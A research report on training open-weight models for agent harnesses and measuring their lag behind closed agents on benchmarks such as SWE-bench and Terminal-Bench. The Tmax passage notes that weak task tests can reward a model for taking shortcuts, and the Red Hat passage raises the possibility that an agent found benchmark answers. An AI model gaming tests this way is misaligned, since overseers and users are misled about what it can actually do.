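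*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested harnesses that make agents follow an organisation's rules when changing its records. Small models made about a tenth as many changes as capable ones, so they rarely got far enough for the harness to matter. Models that already followed the rules gained nothing, and in one condition they did significantly worse. An earlier version of the work had reported improvements in four of five models, but that pattern disappeared in a task-by-task comparison. Other small differences reported in this field could also disappear under such a comparison.

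A model's gain from a harness also depends on more than the model's strength. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, compared four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was consistently better. The gains that Huang and colleagues measured with MemoHarness had no obvious relation to the models' strength. Harness mismatch could cause irregularities like these, because it can affect strong models too.

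With so many influences, the threshold account could become impossible to disprove, since anyone can place the threshold to fit the results. A fair test would fix the threshold in advance. Researchers could first check whether each model can make valid tool calls and finish simple tasks in the harness, then measure its gain on harder tasks. The account would be wrong about weaker models if those that failed the first check gained as much as those that passed. It would also be wrong about them if several weak models with good tool use replaced DeepSeek-R1 in the comparison and gained the most.

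If this account is right, OpenCode will eventually remove a smaller share of failures on ProgramBench as open-weight models improve. If that share keeps rising instead, amplification is the better description. One result already points toward amplification. The largest TransHarness gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 went to the combination of model and harness with the highest starting score, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DeepSeek's own harness, which rose from 89.9% to 95.5%. That gain is about five of 89 tasks, and its confidence interval includes zero.

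## How are open-weight models trained to work in existing harnesses?

Someone with an open-weight model can keep the harness as it is and train the model to use it. The record of an agent run contains the instructions and every tool call and result. A model trained on thousands of these records learns the tools' names and formats, along with habits such as running the tests before finishing, so it needs less guidance from the prompt. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets a model with those habits. The gpt-oss models' habit of calling `apply_patch` probably came from such training.

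### The training recipe

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect tasks, have a teacher model work through them in a harness, and record the runs. They then adjust the weights of another model, the student, to make it more likely to produce the teacher's text and tool calls at each step.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, automatic tests determine the student's reward. Many methods have the student attempt each task several times and compare the results. If attempt *i* of *N* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

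*A<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − (*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r<sub>N</sub>*)/*N*

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose eight of 32 attempts at a task pass and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the task. The tasks therefore have to be ones that the student passes on some attempts and fails on others.

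Developers don't always limit fine-tuning data to the teacher's successful runs. A failed run can still contain many correct tool calls. Among the projects described below, OpenThoughts-Agent and Tmax did not filter their fine-tuning data by success, while CoTrace did.

### OpenThoughts-Agent

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) published a complete training recipe, with its data, code and models, in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 runs that a teacher model produced in the Terminus 2 harness. The teacher was a quantized version of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

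Training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 29.1% to 54.0%, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 7.5% to 26.2%. Its average over seven benchmarks was 44.8%, compared with 40.9% for Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model with open training data. The lead was smaller in bug fixing, where another open model reached 51.0% after training on only 18,000 examples. Raoof and colleagues tested each model in both Terminus 2 and its original harness and reported the better score, so the comparison does not show any drop in score from using the less suitable harness.

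The final fine-tuning took about five hours on 24 machines with four GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours. That excludes the teacher's runs and the much larger amount of compute used to find the recipe. To test each data source, the team fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B for 160 GPU-hours. They tried 95 sources, for a total of about 15,200 GPU-hours. Anyone who reuses the published data can skip this work.

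The choice of tasks made the most difference. After training on 10,000 runs from a single source, Qwen3-8B scored between 0% and 32% on the SWE-bench subset, depending on the source. Training on artificially created bugs gave the best results on SWE-bench, while questions from Super User, a help site for computer users, gave the best results on Terminal-Bench. The team's final mixture drew on four sources. When they recorded more runs of the same tasks, scores stopped rising at about 31,600 examples. When they reworded the tasks from the smallest source, scores kept rising up to 100,000 examples, even though the problems were the same.

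Raoof and colleagues also found that longer runs made better training material. Dropping runs of fewer than five turns raised the score on the SWE-bench subset from 19.3% to 24.7%, with the same total amount of training text. Short runs presumably contain fewer examples of an agent reading a result and changing its approach.

### Adding reinforcement learning

Raoof and colleagues tried reinforcement learning only on Qwen3-8B. Without prior fine-tuning, it barely helped, raising the average score on three benchmarks from 2.7% to 3.6%. A model that scores this low produces few successful runs to learn from. When they started from a version fine-tuned on 10,000 runs, the average rose from 15.1% to 21.7%. On the full set of seven benchmarks, this combination averaged 27.9%, about the same as fine-tuning alone on 100,000 runs (27.4%). The reinforcement learning took 46 hours on 24 GPUs.

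Tasks that work well for reinforcement learning can work poorly for fine-tuning. The best source for reinforcement learning was a set of short programming problems that had ranked 85th of 95 sources for fine-tuning.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to the newer Qwen3.5-9B, after trials in which fine-tuning the model first made it worse. Fine-tuning on the team's own data lowered its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a quick 100-task proxy for Terminal-Bench, from 41.9% to 35.5%, and a larger mixture that included other teams' data lowered it to 31.3%. The same two datasets improved the older Qwen3-8B. Evidently, records from a modestly capable teacher model can help a weak student but harm one that already works well as an agent.

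Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had Gemini 3 Pro write the tasks and their tests. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged that 76% of the 14,601 tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 11% gave away the answer. Weak tests can reward the model being trained for taking shortcuts. After GPT-5.6 Sol repaired what it could, 13,565 tasks remained. Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite after training on the original tasks and 65.6% after training on the final set.

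On the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, the training raised the model's score from 21.0% to 33.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, had a best listed score of 29.8% in either mini-SWE-agent or Terminus 2. The recipe helped a stronger student, Qwen3.6-27B, much less. Its score rose from 42.7% to 44.9%, and its gain on version 2.1 of the benchmark was within the noise.

Each training run took one to two days on eight machines with H100 GPUs, or about 1,500 to 3,100 GPU-hours at the usual eight GPUs per machine. Ivison and colleagues ran the students' attempts in isolated environments on their own servers, and they estimate that renting these environments from a commercial service would have cost about $3,150. They warn that such costs may still be too high for academic groups. Training was also unstable, and runs often collapsed after about 300 steps until the team improved its numerical precision,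 batch settings and servers.

A newer base model can matter as much as the training recipe. Qwen3.5-9B solved 46.2% of SWE-bench Verified before Tmax training and 55.3% afterwards, which put it slightly ahead of the OpenThoughts model, which has more than three times as many parameters. The two teams used different harnesses, but the smaller model already had most of its ability before Ivison and colleagues trained it.

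### Does the training work in other harnesses?

Ivison and colleagues trained a model in their own variant of mini-SWE-agent, then tested it in three other harnesses. The scores are for Terminal-Bench Lite.

| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B | After Tmax training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 12.9 |
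| Terminus 2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 8.2 |

At least half of the gain carried over to each harness. The gain in OpenHands is the most informative about transfer, because OpenHands differs far more from the training harness than the standard mini-SWE-agent does. All the trained scores may be slightly inflated, because the team saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one that did best on this benchmark.

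Other models have transferred much less well. *Orchard* (2026) tested Scale-SWE, a model trained in one harness, and found that it produced only invalid output in any other.

*CoTrace* (2026) studies the same problem more closely. Its researchers alternated between improving a harness and training Qwen3.5-9B to work in it, and kept each change only if it helped on 102 held-out tasks from Tmax. The number of solved tasks rose from 78 to 88 with fine-tuning and from 78 to 90 with reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested the models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes not used in training. They ran each version in mini-SWE-agent and in the harness developed alongside that version.

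| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | In mini-SWE-agent | In its matched harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

In mini-SWE-agent, fine-tuning appeared to make the model ten points worse. Much of the drop occurred because the model didn't complete the procedure. It ended 155 of the 300 tasks without submitting a code change, compared with 64 in its matched harness.

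But the mismatch doesn't fully explain the fine-tuned model's lower score, because even in its matched harness it scored 2.3 points below the original. Its gains on the Tmax tasks did not extend to this benchmark. The model trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original in both harnesses, although its two-point lead in mini-SWE-agent amounts to only six tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the harness the researchers had started from, neither trained version was clearly better than the original.

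Fine-tuning may tie a model more closely to a harness than reinforcement learning does, because the student imitates everything in the record, including details that only make sense with particular tools and prompts. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the student did in successful attempts, so more of its existing behaviour stays intact. The amount of training probably matters too. A full Tmax run used 128,000 attempts (500 steps of 256), whereas the CoTrace researchers used 9,216 (four rounds of 2,304). That difference could explain why Tmax's gains carried over to other harnesses more clearly, even though both teams used the same base model and the same family of tasks.

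Which harness produced the training data also seems to matter. In one version of the experiment, the CoTrace researchers pooled 149 to 308 successful runs per round from all the harnesses they were considering, most of which they later rejected. None of the three models trained on these runs was good enough to keep, but two of the five trained on 30 to 50 runs per round from the chosen harness were. The two datasets also differed in how many runs they took from each task and how recent the runs were, so the choice of harness may explain only part of the difference.

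### Training in several harnesses

Developers can try to avoid this dependence by training one model in several harnesses. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two forms of overfitting to a single harness. A model can rely on the order in which the harness presents the history, and do worse when another harness rearranges or shortens it. It can also rely on the harness's cues for when to reflect and when to stop, and then fail to plan for itself elsewhere. KAT-Coder's developers therefore used mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands during reinforcement learning. They argue that useful differences between harnesses matter more than the number of harnesses.

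The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding models trained with a mix of the two approaches. The developers included runs from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent in the fine-tuning data, then ran reinforcement learning in the harness they ship to customers. They report better results across harnesses, but only from internal tests.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same tasks, one in the ZeroClaw harness alone and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The first copy gained 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, although it hadn't trained in either. The second gained 9.5 and 20.3 points, and it also did better than the first in ZeroClaw. This is good evidence that one model can learn several harnesses without performing worse in any of them. It doesn't show how well the second copy would do in an unfamiliar harness, because that copy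 was tested only in harnesses it had trained in.

Orchard's own model, which learned from several teachers and harnesses, was tested on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Kimi CLI, the last of which was new to it. It scored between 45.0% and 64.3%, far better than Scale-SWE's complete failure, but the choice of harness still made a difference of up to 19 points. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports substantial gains in unseen harnesses after training on a deliberately varied set of configurations.

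Training in variants of one harness may be a cheaper way to get some of this benefit. *Harness-S* (2026) used such variants to bring out abilities that a four-billion-parameter model didn't show in the original harness, then trained the model to show them there too. The trained model scored higher in Claude Code and OpenClaw than a model trained on a fixed mix of harnesses, but lower than it did in the harness it had trained in.

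Someone who needs a model to work in only one harness can train it in that harness. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode, and the model improved on SWE-bench Verified each time. A low-resource actor can therefore adapt an open-weight model to Claude Code without access to Claude's weights, though the improvement may not carry over to another harness.

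### How much do these recipes depend on closed models?

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Developers of closed models worry about it because a competitor could acquire some of a model's skill for the price of using it. The decoy tools in Claude Code were a defence against distillation.

The open recipes rely less on closed teachers than one might expect. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest and the only closed one, produced the worst student. Students of the quantized GLM-4.7 scored 8.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 3.8% for students of GPT-5.3-Codex. This may be because a small student can't easily imitate how a much stronger model solves problems. Open-weight teachers are also used on a larger scale. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes about 430,000 runs from several harnesses, most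 of them by Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

Tmax used two closed models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write and repair tasks, but didn't train the student on their solutions. Ivison and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B write, check and repair about 3,100 tasks for its own training. Training on these tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 49.4% to 62.0%, more than three-quarters of the gain from the full dataset. Writing a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku puzzle, so a model can write useful training problems that it can't yet solve reliably.

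Blocking access to closed models would therefore slow this kind of training but not stop it. It could matter more at an earlier stage, if the open-weight teacher models had learned from closed models. Outsiders can rarely check whether they did. Raoof and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's paper on its V4 models has more than 50 pages on their design and training, but only two paragraphs on the training data.

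## How far behind closed agents are open-weight models in open harnesses?

Better training and better harnesses have improved open-weight agents, but closed agents have improved too. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The two score almost the same on some popular benchmarks, but the gap is much wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. The measured gap also depends on what the tester compares.

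### Three comparisons

A tester can run a closed model and an open-weight model in the same open harness, so that the difference in scores mostly reflects the models. Someone choosing a model for an existing harness needs this comparison. It can still favor one model if the harness offers tools that only that model used in training.

A tester can also run each model in the harness that suits it best. This shows what a user gives up by choosing an open-weight agent over a commercial product such as Claude Code. The performance gap then includes the effect of the closed model's developer fitting the model and harness together.

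Developers' own published scores show what each company achieved with the harness, prompt and token budget it chose. They are useful for checking a set-up, as Mavrin did with gpt-oss-20b, but the difference between two companies' scores does not measure the gap between their models or between the best agents. For example, in a table in the OpenHands post on open models, the open-weight GLM-5.2 is 2.5 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro, based on scores from a developer's comparison and an aggregator. On SWE-bench Verified, where the table's scores come from one tester using one harness, GLM-5.2 is 13.4 points behind.

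How far GLM-5.2 trails closed models also depends on the comparison. Z.ai, which released the model in June 2026, placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI got a similar result when it ran all three in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points below Opus 4.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

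### The same harness for every model

CAISI ran the agent tasks in a simple loop from Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in the 8-bit form that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. To rule out configuration errors, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It tested the closed models with their developers' external safety filters turned off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

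The table gives some of the scores in per cent, with standard errors. Only PortBench and SWE-bench Verified require an agent.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewrite a command-line program in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported fault | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
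| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

In mathematics and science, GLM-5.2 is close to the closed models, although most of these tests are now too easy to separate strong models. On PortBench, it trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points and GPT-5.5 by 36, far more than chance would explain. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't have trained on the answers. Its tasks are also longer and less familiar than fixing a bug, so training on public benchmarks may not explain the whole gap.

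Vals AI ran the same kind of comparison on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, and OpenHands published the results of 17 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, Claude Fable 5 95.0%, the open-weight Kimi K3 93.4%, Opus 4.8 88.6% and GLM-5.2 82.8%. OpenHands wrote that Kimi K3 was ahead of every closed model except Fable 5, but its table also shows GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Kimi K3. OpenHands gives no error margins, but with 500 tasks the standard error for scores this high is about one point, so Kimi K3 and Fable 5 are too close to rank. Kimi K3 took 619 seconds per task, compared with 182 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

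Two independent testers can still measure quite different gaps. GLM-5.2 was 11.8 points behind Opus 4.8 in CAISI's run of SWE-bench Verified and 5.8 points behind in Vals AI's. Opus 4.8 scored about the same in both, while GLM-5.2 scored 7.5 points lower with CAISI. Some of this difference could be due to chance. CAISI's token budget could also have contributed. CAISI stopped each run at a fixed limit that counted output tokens most heavily, so a model that writes more per task would reach the limit sooner. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and budget.

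Bug fixing is also only one kind of work. The OpenHands Index evaluates open and closed models on five kinds, including building new applications and writing tests, and records cost and running time as well as accuracy.

### Each model in its best harness

Red Hat, which sells open-source software, has run several models in more than one harness. The SWE-bench Verified scores below come from the October 2026 version of its *Coding Agent Leaderboard*.

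| Model | Weights | Best score | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 94.0% in OpenCode | 86.8% in Claude Code, 63.2% in Pi |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 86.8% in Claude Code | 83.4% in OpenCode |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 79.8% in Codex | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 79.6% in Claude Code | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 8-bit | Open | 69.4% in Claude Code and Pi | 64.2% in OpenCode |
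| Gemma 4 31B, 8-bit | Open | 61.2% in Claude Code | 60.6% in OpenCode, 57.4% in Pi |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B, 4-bit | Open | 49.8% in Pi | 47.2% in Claude Code, 41.0% in OpenCode |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 37.6% in Claude Code | 32.6% in OpenCode, 23.4% in Pi |

At face value, a fairly small open-weight model in an open harness beats Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Claude Code by seven points. Red Hat gives no error margins, but sampling error on 500 tasks is two or three points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

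There are better reasons to doubt that Qwen3.8-27B is the stronger model. The 8-bit version scored 29 points higher than its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, in OpenCode but three points lower in Pi. A model that had become much better at fixing faults should have improved in both. Its developers may have trained it heavily in harnesses like OpenCode and Claude Code, or the agent may have had some way of finding the answers in those two harnesses. The benchmark can't establish which model is stronger. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed", and at least 16% of its tasks have faulty tests, so any score above 84%, including Opus 4.8's, must include some passes on tasks with faulty tests.

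Without Qwen3.8-27B, the best open-weight result on Red Hat's list is 69.4%, about 17 points behind Opus 4.8. The list leaves out the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so it is weak evidence of the best that open-weight models can do. The overall ranking also needs careful reading, because Red Hat combines several benchmarks through head-to-head comparisons that allow for missing results. Opus 4.6 ranks first among the models with a result from only one of those benchmarks.

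The choice of harness matters less for Opus 4.8 than for most of the open-weight models. Opus 4.8 lost 3.4 points in OpenCode, while gpt-oss-120b scored 14 points lower in its worst harness than in its best.

The measured benefit of a good harness has also shrunk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses SWE-bench results to compare the leading model in a basic loop with the best agent built by outside developers. The better harness raised the success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, and a new generation of models in the basic loop generally failed to match the previous generation's best agent. By late 2025, the gap had narrowed. UK AISI can't tell whether harnesses had become less important, or whether the benchmark had become too easy and harness developers hadn't yet caught up with the new models.

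### Where does the 79.2% for Live-SWE-agent come from?

Some articles cite Live-SWE-agent as proof that an open-source harness brings an open-weight model close to closed systems. One of them, AI Tech Connect's *Live-SWE-agent 79.2%* (2026), reports that Live-SWE-agent scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Live in April 2026.

The benchmark, date and kind of model are all wrong. A news item dated 24 November 2025 on the project's page, *Live-SWE-agent*, gives 79.2% as the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, on SWE-bench Verified. The word "Live" in the harness's name may have caused the confusion with SWE-bench Live, a different benchmark.

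*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a best score of 77.4%, with Gemini 3 Pro, and doesn't contain the 79.2% figure. Every model in its results is closed, as were all three models on an early version of its leaderboard.

The harness is a small change to mini-SWE-agent. The agent starts with only bash, and the prompt allows the model to write scripts and use them as tools. After each step, the harness sends a short message to have the model consider whether a new tool would help. In one task involving library catalogue files, the model wrote a program to display them in readable form. It also wrote file editors that, unlike the usual bash command, warn when they can't find the text to replace.

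A harness that has models make their own tools raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 74.2% to 77.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70.6% to 75.4%. But on a sample of 50 tasks, the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14%, because it didn't understand why it should make tools and often got stuck in a loop. Xia and colleagues conclude that weaker models may lack the reasoning this harness requires. An open-weight model as strong as Claude Sonnet 4.5 might well benefit, but the experiments didn't test this.

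Live-SWE-agent's 79.2% with Opus 4.5 shows that an open harness can do nearly as well as a vendor's own harness with the vendor's model. The project's page describes the score as very close to the one Anthropic obtained in its internal harness. Opus 4.8's small loss in OpenCode is further evidence of this. Live-SWE-agent may not even be the best open harness for Opus 4.5, since Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified*, an aggregator's table from April 2026, lists it at 74.6%, below mini-SWE-agent's 76.2%. If a strong closed model loses only a few points in an open harness, most of the remaining gap between open and closed agents probably comes from the models.

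### How testers turn scores into months

To estimate how many months an open-weight model lags behind closed models, a tester measures its performance, finds when closed models reached that level, and counts the time from then until the open-weight model reached it. Each step involves choices that can change the answer by months.

CAISI estimates levels with item response theory, which psychologists developed to grade exams when students answer different questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

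*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time.

On this scale, GLM-5.2 is about level with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so the lag was about six months. Because the method gives each model a single ability score, it averages GLM-5.2's strong mathematics with its weak results on PortBench. The lag would be shorter with more mathematics in the mix and longer with more private software tasks.

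Epoch AI uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged eight index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

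A simplified example with three models shows how the lag is counted. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0. Gemini 3 Pro followed on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with 151.6. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release, because Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher in November. If no better open-weight model appeared, the lag would grow to more than six months by the end of May. The lag on the day an open-weight model is released is therefore shorter than the average over the following weeks.

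Epoch AI's rule is more lenient than the one in this example. Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and said an open-weight model matched a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The choice of benchmarks can matter just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 about six months behind. The index includes the public benchmarks GPQA and Terminal-Bench, while CAISI also uses private tests. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers push harder to raise scores on public ones. It says its own estimate of a four-month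 gap may therefore be too low.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (Signal and Syntax, *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months on a test in which models reason from photographs of half-built furniture, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for computer security. UK AISI gave four to eight months in its earlier report, based on data from other organisations.

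Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of task that models can complete. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Mozilla's calculation, this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. A small error in either rate would move that date a long way, and Tom's Hardware gives no error margins. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

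It is harder to say whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's earlier study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, compared with four in 2026. This difference is smaller than the two months that Epoch AI's choice of rule can add. All these estimates exclude closed developers' unreleased models, so the lag behind the best models those developers have built is probably longer.

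### What takes the time?

These lags measure how long it takes for comparable weights to become available. A small group also needs a harness that suits the new model, and its members have to learn to use the two together before they have a working agent.

Developers sometimes release a model before its weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released them under its own licence. An 11-day delay is short compared with a lag of four to six months.

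Getting a harness ready usually takes even less time. Developers of open clones had first versions running within hours or days, and a group that already has a harness may only need to change its settings. If the model's developers trained it in that harness, the model can work in it from the first day.

Nobody seems to have measured how long users take to learn a new set-up, so the times in the table are assumptions. The exceptions are the waits for weights, which come from the estimates above, and the last row, which is based on the history of gpt-oss.

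| Case | Wait for weights | Compatible harness | Learning | Share spent waiting for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast copy, experienced users | 120 days | 1 day | 7 days | 94% |
| Slow copy, new users | 120 days | 14 days | 28 days | 74% |
| Slow copy, new users, longer lag | 180 days | 14 days | 28 days | 81% |
| Serious harness mismatch | 120 days | 150 days | 28 days | 40% |

When a harness takes days or weeks, the wait for weights is about three-quarters of the total or more. In the second row, halving that wait would save two months, compared with a week from halving the harness time.

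A serious mismatch changes this. For roughly five months or more after gpt-oss-20b was released, until Mavrin's work in 2026, people could download the model but apparently had no public method for getting its full performance as an agent. Mavrin's repair needed few resources, so the main reason for the delay was probably that nobody had found the cause.

Someone can also have a model's weights but lack the hardware to run them. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). Mozilla describes the model as open, but says most people who have it can't run it. They can pay a hosting company to run it or use a weaker model. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Tom's Hardware points out that this gap is larger than the four-month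 figure suggests.

### How many people run open-weight agents?

The best public data come from OpenRouter, where eight of the ten most-used models by tokens had open weights in August 2026. Chinese companies built seven of those eight. But closed providers took 96% of the money spent on models there in an earlier period, May to September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures that Tom's Hardware quotes.

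The two figures are a year apart, so open models may have gained a lot of business in between. They also measure different things. Open-weight models usually cost much less per token, so they can account for a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue. Agents also use far more tokens than people asking questions, so a few heavy users can push a model up the ranking.

Neither figure gives the number of developers. OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch between models, and its data leave out those who go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI or run a model on their own machine. The 7.5 million monthly developers that aicentral reported for OpenCode include those who use it with closed models.

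Industry analysts think paid work has started to move to open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Their judgement of what the models can do doesn't establish how many customers have switched.

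Many developers probably use both closed and open-weight models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Ars Technica that organisations decide for each kind of work whether to pay for a closed model. A company could use a closed agent for its hardest programming tasks and an open-weight one for routine changes, and would appear in the usage data for both.

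## What does it cost to build a competitive harness and to run it?

Price matters when deciding which work to give to closed agents and which to open-weight ones. People who build their own agent pay to write the harness, tune it through repeated tests, run the model on every task, and maintain the software as models and prices change. Most of the writing and tuning costs come before the agent does useful work, while running and maintenance costs continue as long as people use it.

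### Writing the harness

Hu and colleagues tested how much of a commercial harness's benefit a small harness can provide. They built NanoHarness by adding five components to mini-SWE-agent, then ran each component separately and all five together on the 200 ProgramBench programs. The scores, out of 100, reflect how many tests the rebuilt programs passed.

The tool registry adds commands for reading, writing, editing and finding files. Context compression saves long outputs to disk, leaves a short preview in the prompt, and shortens the history when it grows too long. The agent plans with a to-do list and can load skills when it needs them. Subagents are separate runs of the model that start with an empty history, do part of the job and report back. Hu and colleagues tried two sets of subagents. The general set handled the usual stages of software development, such as design and testing. The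 task-specific set studied the original program's behaviour, compared the copy with it, and reviewed the result before submission.

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Points, Qwen3.7-Max | Points, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Input tokens, Qwen3.7-Max | Input tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| Tool registry | +3.54 to +4.57 across the two models | see left | +8% | +19% |
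| Skills | Gain | Larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| Planning | Small gain | Small gain | +21% | +4% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss | +10% | +52% |
| All components (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

The tool registry added 4.57 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.54 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With all its components, NanoHarness raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 50.25, compared with 51.68 in OpenCode and 52.33 in Claude Code. NanoHarness achieved 78% of Claude Code's improvement over mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.7-Max and 81% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

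Much of the improvement seems to come from studying the original program better. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and its copy passed 25% of the tests. NanoHarness ran it 43 times and passed 68%. With the calendar program calcurse, mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times and passed 62%, while NanoHarness ran it 45 times and passed 75%. The task-specific subagents may help less elsewhere, because they compare a copy with an original, which is almost exactly the ProgramBench task.

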